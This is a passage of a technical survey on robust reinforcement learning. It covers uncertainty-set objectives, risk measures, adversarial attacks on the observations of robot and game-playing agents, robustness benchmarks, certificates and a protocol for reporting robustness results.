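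Physical quantities such as temperature and friction usually change slowly, so *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* limits how far the adversary can move such a parameter in one step. Suppose the payment for a delivery can drift from 1 down to 0.5. If the adversary can change the payment at will, the courier is guaranteed only 5 over ten deliveries. Limiting the fall to 0.1 per delivery raises the guarantee to 6, and limiting it to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 9.45.

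Limiting the rate of change helps less in long runs. Over 1,000 deliveries, the guarantee is only 0.51 per delivery even with the slower drift, because the payment reaches its lowest value after 50 deliveries and stays there. A rate limit helps more when different values are harmful in different states. For example, it prevents an adversary from making a robot heavy for one step and light for the next.

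*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* proposes three algorithms that differ in how much information the agent's state includes. In tests on simulated MuJoCo robots, they produced policies that were robust without being overly conservative.

Linking perturbations over time does not always weaken the adversary. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study attacks on observations in tasks where the agent must also keep a safety cost below a limit. If $p_t$ is the shift in the observation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

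$$\lVert p_t-p_{t-1}\rVert\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert.$$

The permitted change grows after every non-zero shift. If the first shift and the initial limit are both 0.1 and $\alpha=0.5$, the next three shifts can be 0.25, 0.53 and 1.06. Unless a separate budget limits the total size of the shifts, this rule lets the attack build up, so it is more useful for testing agents than for reducing conservatism. On four tasks, the defence in *TCRL* reduced the safety cost under such attacks by a factor of up to 191 and raised the reward by a factor of up to 1.34.

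### Replacing the worst case with another objective

Designers can also keep the set of models and change how they compare policies. They can use percentile optimization, or average over the possible models, which is often called soft robustness. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over only the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between the policy's return and the best return achievable with knowledge of the true model.

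The table applies these rules to the bold and cautious policies over 100 models. In the last column, the bold policy earns −100 instead of 4 in the one bad model. For regret, suppose the best possible return is 5 in that model and 10 in the others.

| Rule | Cautious policy | Bold policy, 4 in the bad model | Bold policy, −100 in the bad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 5 | 4 | −100 |
| Return reached with 95% probability | 5 | 10 | 10 |
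| CVaR, worst 5% | 5 | 8.8 | −12 |
| Average | 5 | 9.94 | 8.9 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 5 | 1 | 105 |

If the bad model is only slightly worse for the bold policy, every rule except the worst-case rule chooses that policy. If the bad model is disastrous for it, CVaR and regret switch to the cautious policy, while the average and the percentile rule still choose the bold one. The bold policy's score under the percentile rule doesn't change at all, because the disaster has a probability of only 1 percent. A percentile rule on its own is therefore a poor choice for a designer who worries about rare disasters.

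Averaging is harder than it seems if the true model stays fixed. Benyamine and colleagues illustrate this with a process that earns 1 at every step until it ends. It continues after each step with an unknown probability $X$, and all values of $X$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With $\gamma=1/2$, the average return is

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{1-x/2}\,dx=2\ln2\approx1.39.$$

A Bellman equation that uses the average probability of continuing, 0.5, gives only 1.33. It does not account for how a process that has already lasted several steps probably has a high $X$ and will last longer.

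Unlike the worst-case return, regret gives little weight to models in which no policy does well. In the small example with $p$ between 0.4 and 1, suppose the agent plays $a_1$ with probability $x$. Its regret is largest either at $p=1$, where it is $4.74(1-x)$, or at $p=0.4$, where it is $4.74\times0.2x$. The two are equal at $x=5/6$.

| Policy | Return at $p=0.8$ | Lowest return | Largest regret |
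|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | 3.79 | 1.89 | 0.95 |
| $a_1$ five times in six | 3.32 | 2.05 | 0.79 |
| Coin toss | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The minimax-regret policy gives up a third as much natural return as the coin toss. But its guaranteed return is lower, and low regret is of little use if even the best possible return would be unacceptable.

Minimax regret is also hard to compute. Rigter proposes an approximation for MDPs with a set of candidate models. It can treat short sequences of actions as single choices, which captures some of the links between uncertain quantities but requires more computation. An earlier version of this work claimed that the method was exact under certain assumptions, but Rigter's thesis corrects this.

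### Policies that adapt after deployment

A fixed policy has to handle every model in the uncertainty set for as long as it runs, while an agent that can learn after deployment needs to be cautious only until it has identified the true model.

Suppose $p$ is either 0.8 or 0.2 and never changes. A memoryless policy can guarantee a return of only 2.37, which it gets by tossing a coin to choose its action. An agent with a memory can count how many results favoured each value, play the better action for the value with the higher count, and toss a coin when the counts are equal. It chooses the right action 80 percent of the time after one visit to the start, and 94 percent after five. Its expected return is about 3.3 whichever value is true, compared with 3.79 for an agent that knew $p$ from the beginning.

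A Bayes-adaptive MDP formalizes this approach. The agent starts with a probability for each possible model, updates these probabilities after every transition, and treats them as part of the state. It can then plan to gather information when doing so is worthwhile. Rigter notes that a Bayes-adaptive MDP is a special kind of POMDP, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems.

Rigter's method guards against both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by maximizing the CVaR of the return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, using tree search and Bayesian optimization. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the model and shrinks as the agent gathers data. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that remains even if the agent knows the model perfectly. A robust MDP handles only epistemic uncertainty, because its objective uses a policy's average return within each model. Averaging makes sense for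 a policy that will run many times, since good and bad luck then even out.

Adaptation is only a partial remedy for conservatism. It comes too late if the first mistake is fatal, and it fails against an adversary that keeps changing the model. The agent can also draw the wrong conclusions if the true model was not among those it considered.

### Risk measures as robust MDPs

CVaR is closely related to robust MDPs, even when the planner has an exact model and the only risk is bad luck. The earlier action has three outcomes, worth 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The worst 40 percent of cases are all the zeros and an equal number of sixes, so their average, the CVaR at 40 percent, is 3.

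An adversary can produce the same number. Let it change the probabilities in any way that does not multiply any of them by more than $1/0.4=2.5$. It raises the probability of the worst outcome from 0.2 to 0.5 and gives the remaining 0.5 to the middle one, for an expected value of 3. In general, if outcome $\omega$ has probability $\hat P(\omega)$ and a value of $X(\omega)$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(X)=\min_{P}\left\{\sum_\omega P(\omega)X(\omega)\;:\;0\le P(\omega)\le\frac{\hat P(\omega)}{\lambda}\right\},$$

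where $P$ must be a probability distribution. An agent that worries about the worst 40 percent of its luck therefore behaves like one that maximizes its average return but distrusts the probabilities.

The same equivalence holds for all coherent risk measures. These satisfy four conditions:

- A return that is never lower gets a score at least as high.
- Adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the score.
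- Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Mixing two returns gives a score at least as high as the same mixture of their scores.

When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure equals the lowest expected value over some compact convex set of distributions. If a measure satisfies all the conditions except the one about multiplication, the adversary may choose any distribution, but its choice adds a penalty to the expected value that depends on the distribution. Researchers sometimes call this penalized version soft robustness too, so the term refers to two different methods.

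Grand-Clément shows that when a planner applies CVaR to the total return of a multi-step run, the adversary gets a single budget for the whole run. It can multiply each transition's probability by a factor, but the product of these factors along any path cannot exceed $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.05$ this limit is 20, so the adversary can double the probability of a bad transition at most four times along a path.

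This budget links the adversary's choices at different times and in different states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and its transition probabilities may depend on the whole history. Applying CVaR separately at every step gives each state-action pair its own limit of $1/\lambda$, which removes these links. The result is an ordinary sa-rectangular robust MDP, which the planner can solve with a Bellman equation.

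Applying CVaR step by step is convenient but much more cautious. Suppose that each of ten independent coin tosses earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the planner uses CVaR at 50 percent. The worst half of all runs earns 3.77 on average. But the worst half of outcomes for a single toss is tails, so the step-by-step calculation gives a total of 0. It assumes tails on all ten tosses, just as the courier's adversary closed all ten roads.

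The example also helps explain the theorem of Benyamine and colleagues on which objectives allow a Bellman equation when the model is unknown. They prove that under any such objective, the score of the sum of two independent quantities must equal the sum of their scores. CVaR does not have this property. Calculating the score step by step can also make it depend on when rewards arrive, as well as on their total.

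An exception is the entropic risk measure,

$$-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda X}\right].$$

Here the adversary incurs a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal probabilities. The divergence over a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so in a run of fixed length without discounting, the planner gets the same score whether the penalty applies to the whole run or to each step. But the score is not coherent, because doubling all rewards does not generally double it.

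### Setting the adversary's strength during training

An adversary that is too strong can leave an agent with nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly distorted observation in open country, but the same distortion on the bridge makes crossing impossible. If there is another route, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge. Otherwise, attacks on the bridge must be weak enough that the agent can still learn to cross.

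Their method therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. For each state and action, let $Q_{\text{nom}}$ be the best possible return without attacks and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best possible return against the strongest permitted attack. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if an agent that has adapted to it can still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\left(Q_{\text{nom}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\right).$$

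With returns of 100 and 20 and $\alpha=0.6$, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach.

If the attacks use their full allowance, the agent in effect compares actions by a weighted average, $\alpha Q_{\text{nom}}+(1-\alpha)Q_{\text{worst}}$. Suppose a short route is worth 10 without attacks and 2 in the worst case, and a safer route is worth 8 without attacks and 6 in the worst case. At $\alpha=0.6$ the short route averages 6.8 and the safer route 7.2, so the agent takes the safer route. At $\alpha=0.75$ the averages are 8 and 7.5, so it takes the short one.

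In a small grid with dangerous cells and a large uncertainty set, robust value iteration produced an agent that never went to the goal. A reward-preserving version with $\alpha=0.3$ reached it, but its guarantees are weaker than those of robust value iteration because the weighted averages generally do not satisfy the Bellman equation of any MDP. The uncertainty set must also not be too large, because if the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the same for every action and the agent has no reason to prefer safer routes.

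For neural networks, Schott and colleagues replace the unknown optimal policies with a copy of the agent that changes more slowly than the agent itself. Critics estimate this copy's return at different attack strengths. A training step against observation attacks works as follows:

1. Estimate the copy's return from the current state without attacks and at the maximum strength, and compute the return that the attack must preserve.
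2. Check 40 strengths and find the largest one that preserves this return.
3. Draw the actual strength at random, usually no higher than this value, so that the critics see a wide range of attacks.
4. Shift the observation by that amount, in the direction that most reduces the estimated value of the resulting action.
5. Let the agent act, and use the result to update the agent and the critics.

They fine-tuned a trained soft actor-critic agent on HalfCheetah in this way for 30 million steps, with three random starts per setting. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns over the whole range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well near that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random from a fixed range gave broader protection. The agent trained with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than these agents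 under attack and kept a higher natural return.

In their deep-learning experiments, Schott and colleagues test only one robot and only attacks on observations. They leave attacks on the dynamics to future work, although changed dynamics kept the agent from reaching the goal in their grid example.

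## Measuring robustness with attacks and benchmarks

Robust training is worth the loss in natural return only if it gives enough protection, and protection is hard to measure. When a problem is small enough to represent in a table, a tester can often compute a policy's worst-case return exactly. For a robot with a neural-network policy and dozens of sensors, the tester can only try some perturbations and report the lowest return among them. An untried perturbation may do more harm, so this score is an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a weak test makes the policy look more robust than it is.

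### One agent under six attacks

In their 2021 experiments on the four-legged Ant, Zhang and colleagues attacked the same PPO agent in six ways. Every attack could shift each rescaled sensor reading by up to 0.15. The table gives average returns over 50 runs, with an SA-PPO agent for comparison.

| Attack | How it chooses the false readings | PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,687 | 4,292 |
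| Random noise | At random | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Critic | Follows the gradient of a critic's value estimates | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Snooping | Trains an imitation of the agent and attacks that | 3,668 | 4,079 |
| Maximal action difference | Changes the agent's action as much as possible | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Robust Sarsa | Looks for harmful actions with a specially trained critic | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned adversary | Learns by trial and error which shifts lower the total return | −872 | 2,511 |

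Random sensor noise reduces the PPO agent's return by 7 percent, while the maximal-action-difference attack reduces it by 69 percent. Testing with random noise alone would therefore underestimate the harm that sensor errors can do. The maximal-action-difference attack seeks large changes in the agent's actions, but such changes are not always harmful. The Robust Sarsa attack accounts for an action's consequences, and the learned adversary can also plan several steps ahead.

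Random noise is a weak test of robustness because it rarely produces a harmful sequence of errors. Suppose a robot falls only after five harmful errors in a row, and one random error in ten is harmful. The chance that random noise starts such a sequence at a given step is 1 in 100,000, while an adversary can start one immediately.

The choice of attack also affects which agent looks more robust. On HalfCheetah, PPO with memory scores higher than ATLA without memory under the Robust Sarsa attack (2,899 versus 2,170) but lower under the learned adversary (−886 versus 2,709).

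Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 learned adversaries per agent, with different settings, and reported the most harmful one. The Robust Sarsa attack still did more damage to 5 of the 28 agents they tested. A perfect learned adversary would never do less damage than another attack, so the search must have missed the worst case for those 5 agents.

Taking the lowest of many measured returns causes a smaller error in the other direction. If the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of 1,000, an average over 50 runs has a standard error of 141. The lowest average among 200 equally strong adversaries would be about 390 too low by chance. Testing the selected adversary again on new runs removes this error.

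### What the benchmark suites perturb

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, note that researchers usually test robust policies against one type of uncertainty, in environments built for the purpose. Their suite has more than sixty tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself. The disturbances may be random or adversarial, and include changed dynamics and outside forces such as wind. Users can combine disturbances and set how often they occur. Gu and colleagues report significant deficiencies in both the standard and the robust algorithms they tested.

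*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) presents the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which has six MuJoCo tasks and two types of uncertainty set. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) says the suite supports domain randomization, probabilistic action robustness and adversarial dynamics. It also describes the suite as new and not yet widely adopted.

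Two benchmarks from June 2026 focus on false observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested defences that can be added to a trained agent, such as averaging its last three observations. They trained six agents, using DQN, PPO and SAC on a lunar landing task and a highway driving task. They tested each agent with one of three gradient attacks or none, and with one of seven defences or none, for a total of 192 combinations. The score is the area under the curve of return against perturbation budget, divided by the same area without attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

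Some defences did more harm than the attacks. In the highway task, a ten-step gradient attack left SAC's score at 1.00, but averaging the observations reduced it to 0.53, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones reduced it to 0.17. In the lunar landing task, however, averaging raised SAC's score under the same attack from 0.59 to 0.75.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests five attacks on four agents across 20 simulated tasks. Each agent learns a model of its surroundings from camera images and uses it to predict future events. The attacks are designed to change the agent's action, make its choice of action more random, lower its value estimate, disturb its memory, or make its observations differ from its predictions.

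The most robust agent scored 0.82 under random noise on the ten DeepMind Control tasks, and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks. Lowering the value estimate was the strongest attack in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making actions more random was strongest in 28. Changing the action directly, the most obvious attack, was strongest in only 12. A benchmark that used only one of these attacks would have missed the strongest one in at least 60 percent of the combinations.

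Attacks on the first half of a run did more damage than attacks on the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, which carries early errors forward. But an early fall also loses more reward than a late one, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Attacks on every second image were still harmful, while attacks on every sixth had little effect.

### Testing on the perturbations used in training

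An agent can learn to resist only the perturbations it met in training. RARL's walkers may have done this, since the new adversary used to test them pushed at the same points as the old one. Gu and colleagues therefore distinguish tests in which the disturbance is present during both training and testing from tests in which it appears only after training. The first kind shows how well an algorithm solves the problem its designer specified, but only the second shows how it copes with something the designer left out.

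Testing defences raises a similar problem. In RoAd-RL, the attack computes its perturbation against the undefended policy, and the defence then filters the result, but a real attacker might know about the filter. In the ARB4WM tests, Zhang and colleagues found that compressing or smoothing the images recovered part of the lost performance against attacks that ignored these steps, but helped less against attacks that accounted for them.

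A defence can make a gradient attack fail while leaving the agent vulnerable. If the defence rounds every sensor reading, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push a reading over a rounding boundary and alter the agent's input. Learned adversaries can still find such changes because they don't need gradients through the defence.

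Unexpected results can reveal a faulty attack. Against DQN in lunar landing, Mohan and colleagues' ten-step attack did less damage than their single-step attack with the same budget (0.85 against 0.79). More steps should make the attack stronger, so either the step size was poorly chosen or the quantity the attack maximizes doesn't predict lost return well.

### Budgets that look equal but are not

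A budget of 0.1 might mean a tenth of a radian, a tenth of a newton or a 10 percent chance of losing control. Comparing a policy's robustness across these budgets is meaningful only if there is a way to relate their scales.

Perturbation budgets can differ even for the same sensors. RoAd-RL limits the change in each reading separately for agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. In lunar landing, which has eight readings, a limit of 0.05 on each reading allows a change of length 0.14, nearly three times what a length limit of 0.05 allows. In the highway task, which has 25 readings, the ratio is five. SAC therefore faced much smaller perturbations than DQN, so their scores are not directly comparable.

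One solution is to set the budgets from measured errors, for example the shift that a real sensor or motor exceeds only one time in a hundred. Another is to choose budgets that each lower the return of a reference policy by the same amount, such as 20 percent. With the second method, the comparison depends on the reference policy and on the attack used to calibrate the budgets.

### Size limits that miss meaningful changes

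The usual limit on image attacks is a maximum change per pixel, which poorly measures how much an image's meaning changes. Moving the edge between a black and a white area by one pixel changes some pixels by their full range, 17 times a limit of 15/255, although a person would hardly notice. Removing a distant pedestrian changes what a driver should do, even though it may change few pixels.

Korkmaz drew attention to this limitation and attacked agents with natural image changes such as rotations and shifts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and generate false images with a diffusion model. Their attack, SHIFT, works as follows:

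1. Train the model to generate a plausible next image from the last few images and actions.
2. During the attack, steer the model towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state.
3. Correct the image with a second network, trained to recognize realistic ones.

One version of the attack uses the true history and might delete a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate scene. Another uses the false images the agent has already seen, and so builds a consistent but imaginary sequence of events.

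Sun and colleagues tested the attacks on DP-DQN, the image version of Sun and Zheng's belief-based method. In the game Freeway, where an ordinary agent scores 34.1 without an attack, DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under pixel-limited attacks. Rotating the image by one degree reduced its score to 27.2, and shifting the image slightly reduced it to 26.8. SHIFT reduced it to 21.8 with the true history and to 10.6 with the imaginary one. In Pong, DP-DQN scored 19.3 against pixel changes of up to 15/255, but both versions of SHIFT reduced its score to nearly −21, the lowest possible.

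The attacker needs a lot of information for this, including the true state, the policy and its defences. When SHIFT with the true history attacked only a quarter of the steps in Freeway, DP-DQN scored 28.0, about the same as under the best pixel attacks.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If an image shows no trace of a pedestrian, an agent that receives only this image cannot brake in response to the pedestrian. A fair test would compare the agent's return with the best return any policy could achieve under the same attack.

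### Differences between training runs

If an algorithm's returns under attack vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 500, the best of five agents will score about 580 above the average. A researcher who reports only the best agent can therefore make an ordinary method look like an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this by reporting the median of their 21 agents. The scores of the 6th- and 16th-ranked agents give a range that contains the true median with 97 percent probability. Reporting that range would show how much of a difference between methods could be luck.

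More test runs cannot replace more training runs. RoAd-RL includes 115,200 test episodes, but they all come from the same six trained agents, and its random seeds vary only the tests.

Measured robustness also depends on when training stops. For one Hopper agent trained with ATLA, memory and a smoothness penalty, the return under the Robust Sarsa attack was 1,089 after 60 percent of training, 3,181 after 80 percent and 2,244 at the end. A researcher who uses attacks to pick the most robust checkpoint needs a separate set of attacks to measure its robustness.

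### Choosing the number to report

A policy can have a good average return across perturbations and still do badly under the worst one. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a non-robust method that had a good average return, but whose worst-case return dropped drastically when an adversary altered its actions. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* gives separate scores for the worst slowly changing parameters, the worst fixed parameters and the average over fixed parameters.

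"Worst case" can mean different things. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), it means the lowest return on an evenly spaced grid of simulator settings. With ten values per parameter, three parameters require 1,000 settings and ten would require ten billion. A grid can also miss a harmful setting between its points, and it doesn't cover parameters that change during a run.

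The average return may not be close to the return of any single run. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, an ATLA agent on HalfCheetah averaged 2,170 with a standard deviation of 2,097, so some runs must have scored far below the average.

The area under a curve of return against attack budget can hide a collapse in return. With RoAd-RL's budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, a policy that keeps 75 percent of its return at every budget gets the same score, 0.75, as one that loses nothing up to 0.025 and everything at 0.05.

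Ratios can mislead when the return without an attack is low. In lunar landing, the PPO agent with no defence scored up to 1.47 under attack, which would imply that the attacks improved it. Mohan and colleagues explain that this agent was barely better than random, so small perturbations sometimes helped it by accident. In highway driving, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence. This suggests that it hardly reacts to its observations, so false ones don't affect it even if it drives badly.

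### When ordinary algorithms match robust ones

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop, Panerati and colleagues compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two robust ones, RARL and RAP. RAP extends RARL by training against a group of adversaries. All four learned to balance a pole on a cart, with no disturbances injected during training. The researchers then disturbed the observations, the actions or the pole itself with random noise, a lasting shift, a brief jolt or one of two repeating waves.

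The ordinary algorithms did about as well as the robust ones. Under random forces on the pole, RARL and RAP had no significant advantage over PPO. When a constant force disturbed the actions, PPO did best overall, and its performance stayed almost ideal up to 5 newtons. RARL was slightly better when the constant force acted on the pole, and RAP was best under random noise in the actions.

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP agents at several noise levels and tested each agent at several others. Agents trained without noise nearly always did best, even in noisy tests. Adding noise to the observations during training reduced performance almost to zero. Training PPO for twice as long did not change the pattern.

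These results are harder to interpret because the scoring method can favor policies that fail early. It divides the return of a run by the number of steps before the run ends, and a run can end early because the pole falls. A policy that earns 0.9 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole therefore scores higher than one that earns 0.8 per step for the full 250 steps. Glossop (2022) explains in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly.

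Glossop and colleagues also conclude that all four methods withstand disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or outside forces. But they measured the three kinds of disturbance in different units, so this conclusion depends on the range they chose for each.

Results from newer benchmarks only partly match the earlier ones. Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in both robust and ordinary algorithms. In RobustRLlib, which compared 17 robust algorithms, the robust ones did better on average than ordinary ones. RoAd-RL and ARB4WM don't compare robustly trained agents with ordinary ones, so their results can't show which kind does better.

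The type of disturbance probably explains much of the disagreement. Glossop and colleagues used fixed disturbance patterns that did not adapt to the policy, on a simple task that ordinary algorithms already solve well. On Ant, PPO also outscored SA-PPO under random noise, and robust training helped only under stronger attacks. The Glossop study is therefore good evidence that robust training may not help against everyday noise, but weak evidence about worst-case disturbances.

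### Certificates: a lower bound on the return

A certificate is a proof that a policy's return stays above a certain value under every perturbation within a budget. An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. If an attack lowers a policy's return to 175 and a certificate guarantees 147 for the same policy and budget, the worst-case return is between 147 and 175.

Many certificates rely on smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation before the policy sees it. Suppose an attacker shifts an observation by $\delta$, and the agent adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each reading. The noisy versions of the true and the shifted observation then overlap. Their total variation distance is

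$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Whatever the policy does with the observation, the attack cannot change the probabilities of its actions, or of anything that follows from them, by more than this distance.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, turn this idea into a bound in five steps:

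1. Run the smoothed policy many times without an attack and record the returns.
2. Convert the attacker's budget into a limit on how far the distribution of runs can move.
3. Find the worst distribution within that limit. As with Kullback–Leibler sets, a dual formula reduces this to a search over a few numbers, here two.
4. Keep the numbers found by the search and estimate the bound again from a larger sample of runs.
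5. Subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with 99 percent confidence.

A simplified version shows how loose such bounds can be. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 200, the smoothed policy averages 190 over 10,000 runs, and $\sigma=0.2$. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can shift at most 19.7 percent of the probability, which lowers the average return by at most 39.5. Subtracting this and a 3.3 margin for sampling error from 190 leaves a guaranteed average return of 147. The guarantee falls to 50 at a budget of 0.4, and at a budget of 1 it is no better than the minimum possible return of 0.

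This calculation uses no information about how the policy responds to its observations. Attacks on the observations can't reduce the return of a policy that ignores them, but its certificate falls just as quickly. More noise improves the bound for a given natural return, but it usually makes the agent act less precisely, which lowers that return. The certificate also covers only the smoothed policy, not the original.

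The budget usually limits the total perturbation over the whole run. Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacks on Ant to shift each of 111 readings by 0.15 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, these shifts have a combined Euclidean length of about 50. Li and colleagues consider budgets of at most 1, and their derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They support this assumption by citing Kumar and colleagues, who proved that an attack spread over a run can be converted into one that uses its whole budget at the first step.

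Other certificates check individual decisions. CROP, a method from 2022, calculates how large a shift must be before the smoothed policy changes its action. It can then follow every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause and find the lowest return. This gives tighter bounds, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce more than a million sequences.

Earlier certificates mostly bound the average return. In September 2026, Li and colleagues instead bounded the entropic risk measure, which also penalizes variation between runs. They trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion on lunar landing, pole balancing and a machine maintenance problem. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, especially at large budgets, even when the bound was for the ordinary average. Too much risk aversion lowered it because the policies became overly cautious. In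 the maintenance problem, for example, a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so misreading the machine's wear is less likely to change its decision. However, repairing too early wastes money.

At large budgets, these bounds depend mostly on a policy's worst runs. In lunar landing, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so at a budget of 0.2 the formula above already allows 95 percent of the probability to move. This may be why policies trained to avoid bad runs did better there. Li and colleagues do not compare their bounds with actual attacks, so the gap between the certified and the true worst case in their tests is unknown.

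### A reporting protocol

These problems suggest what a researcher should do and report when claiming that a policy is robust:

1. State what the adversary can change, what it knows, and whether its budget applies to each step or to the whole run. Give budgets in physical units where possible.
2. Report the natural return and the return at several attack strengths. Include one at which every policy fails, since an attack that never succeeds may be faulty.
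3. Use random noise, gradient attacks and adversaries trained from scratch against the finished policy, with all its defences in place. Put the same effort into attacking every policy, and report how many attacks were tried.
4. Select the strongest attack on one set of runs and measure its effect on another.
5. Keep at least one kind of disturbance out of training and tuning. For image-based agents, include changes that alter the meaning of the scene.
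6. Train many agents per method, and report the median and the range rather than the best.
7. Give the lowest return over all attacks, the average of the worst 5 percent of runs, and how often the agent fails completely. Show the original returns next to any ratio or area.
8. If a certificate is available, report it next to the strongest attack on the same smoothed policy, with the same budget.

The full protocol takes a lot of compute because training 100 to 200 adversaries against each of 21 agents requires 2,100 to 4,200 training runs for one method on one robot. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of runs by ranking their agents with four less compute-intensive attacks and training adversaries only against the median agent. However, the median agent under these attacks may not rank in the middle under a strong one. A researcher can check this by training adversaries against a few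 other agents from the ranking.
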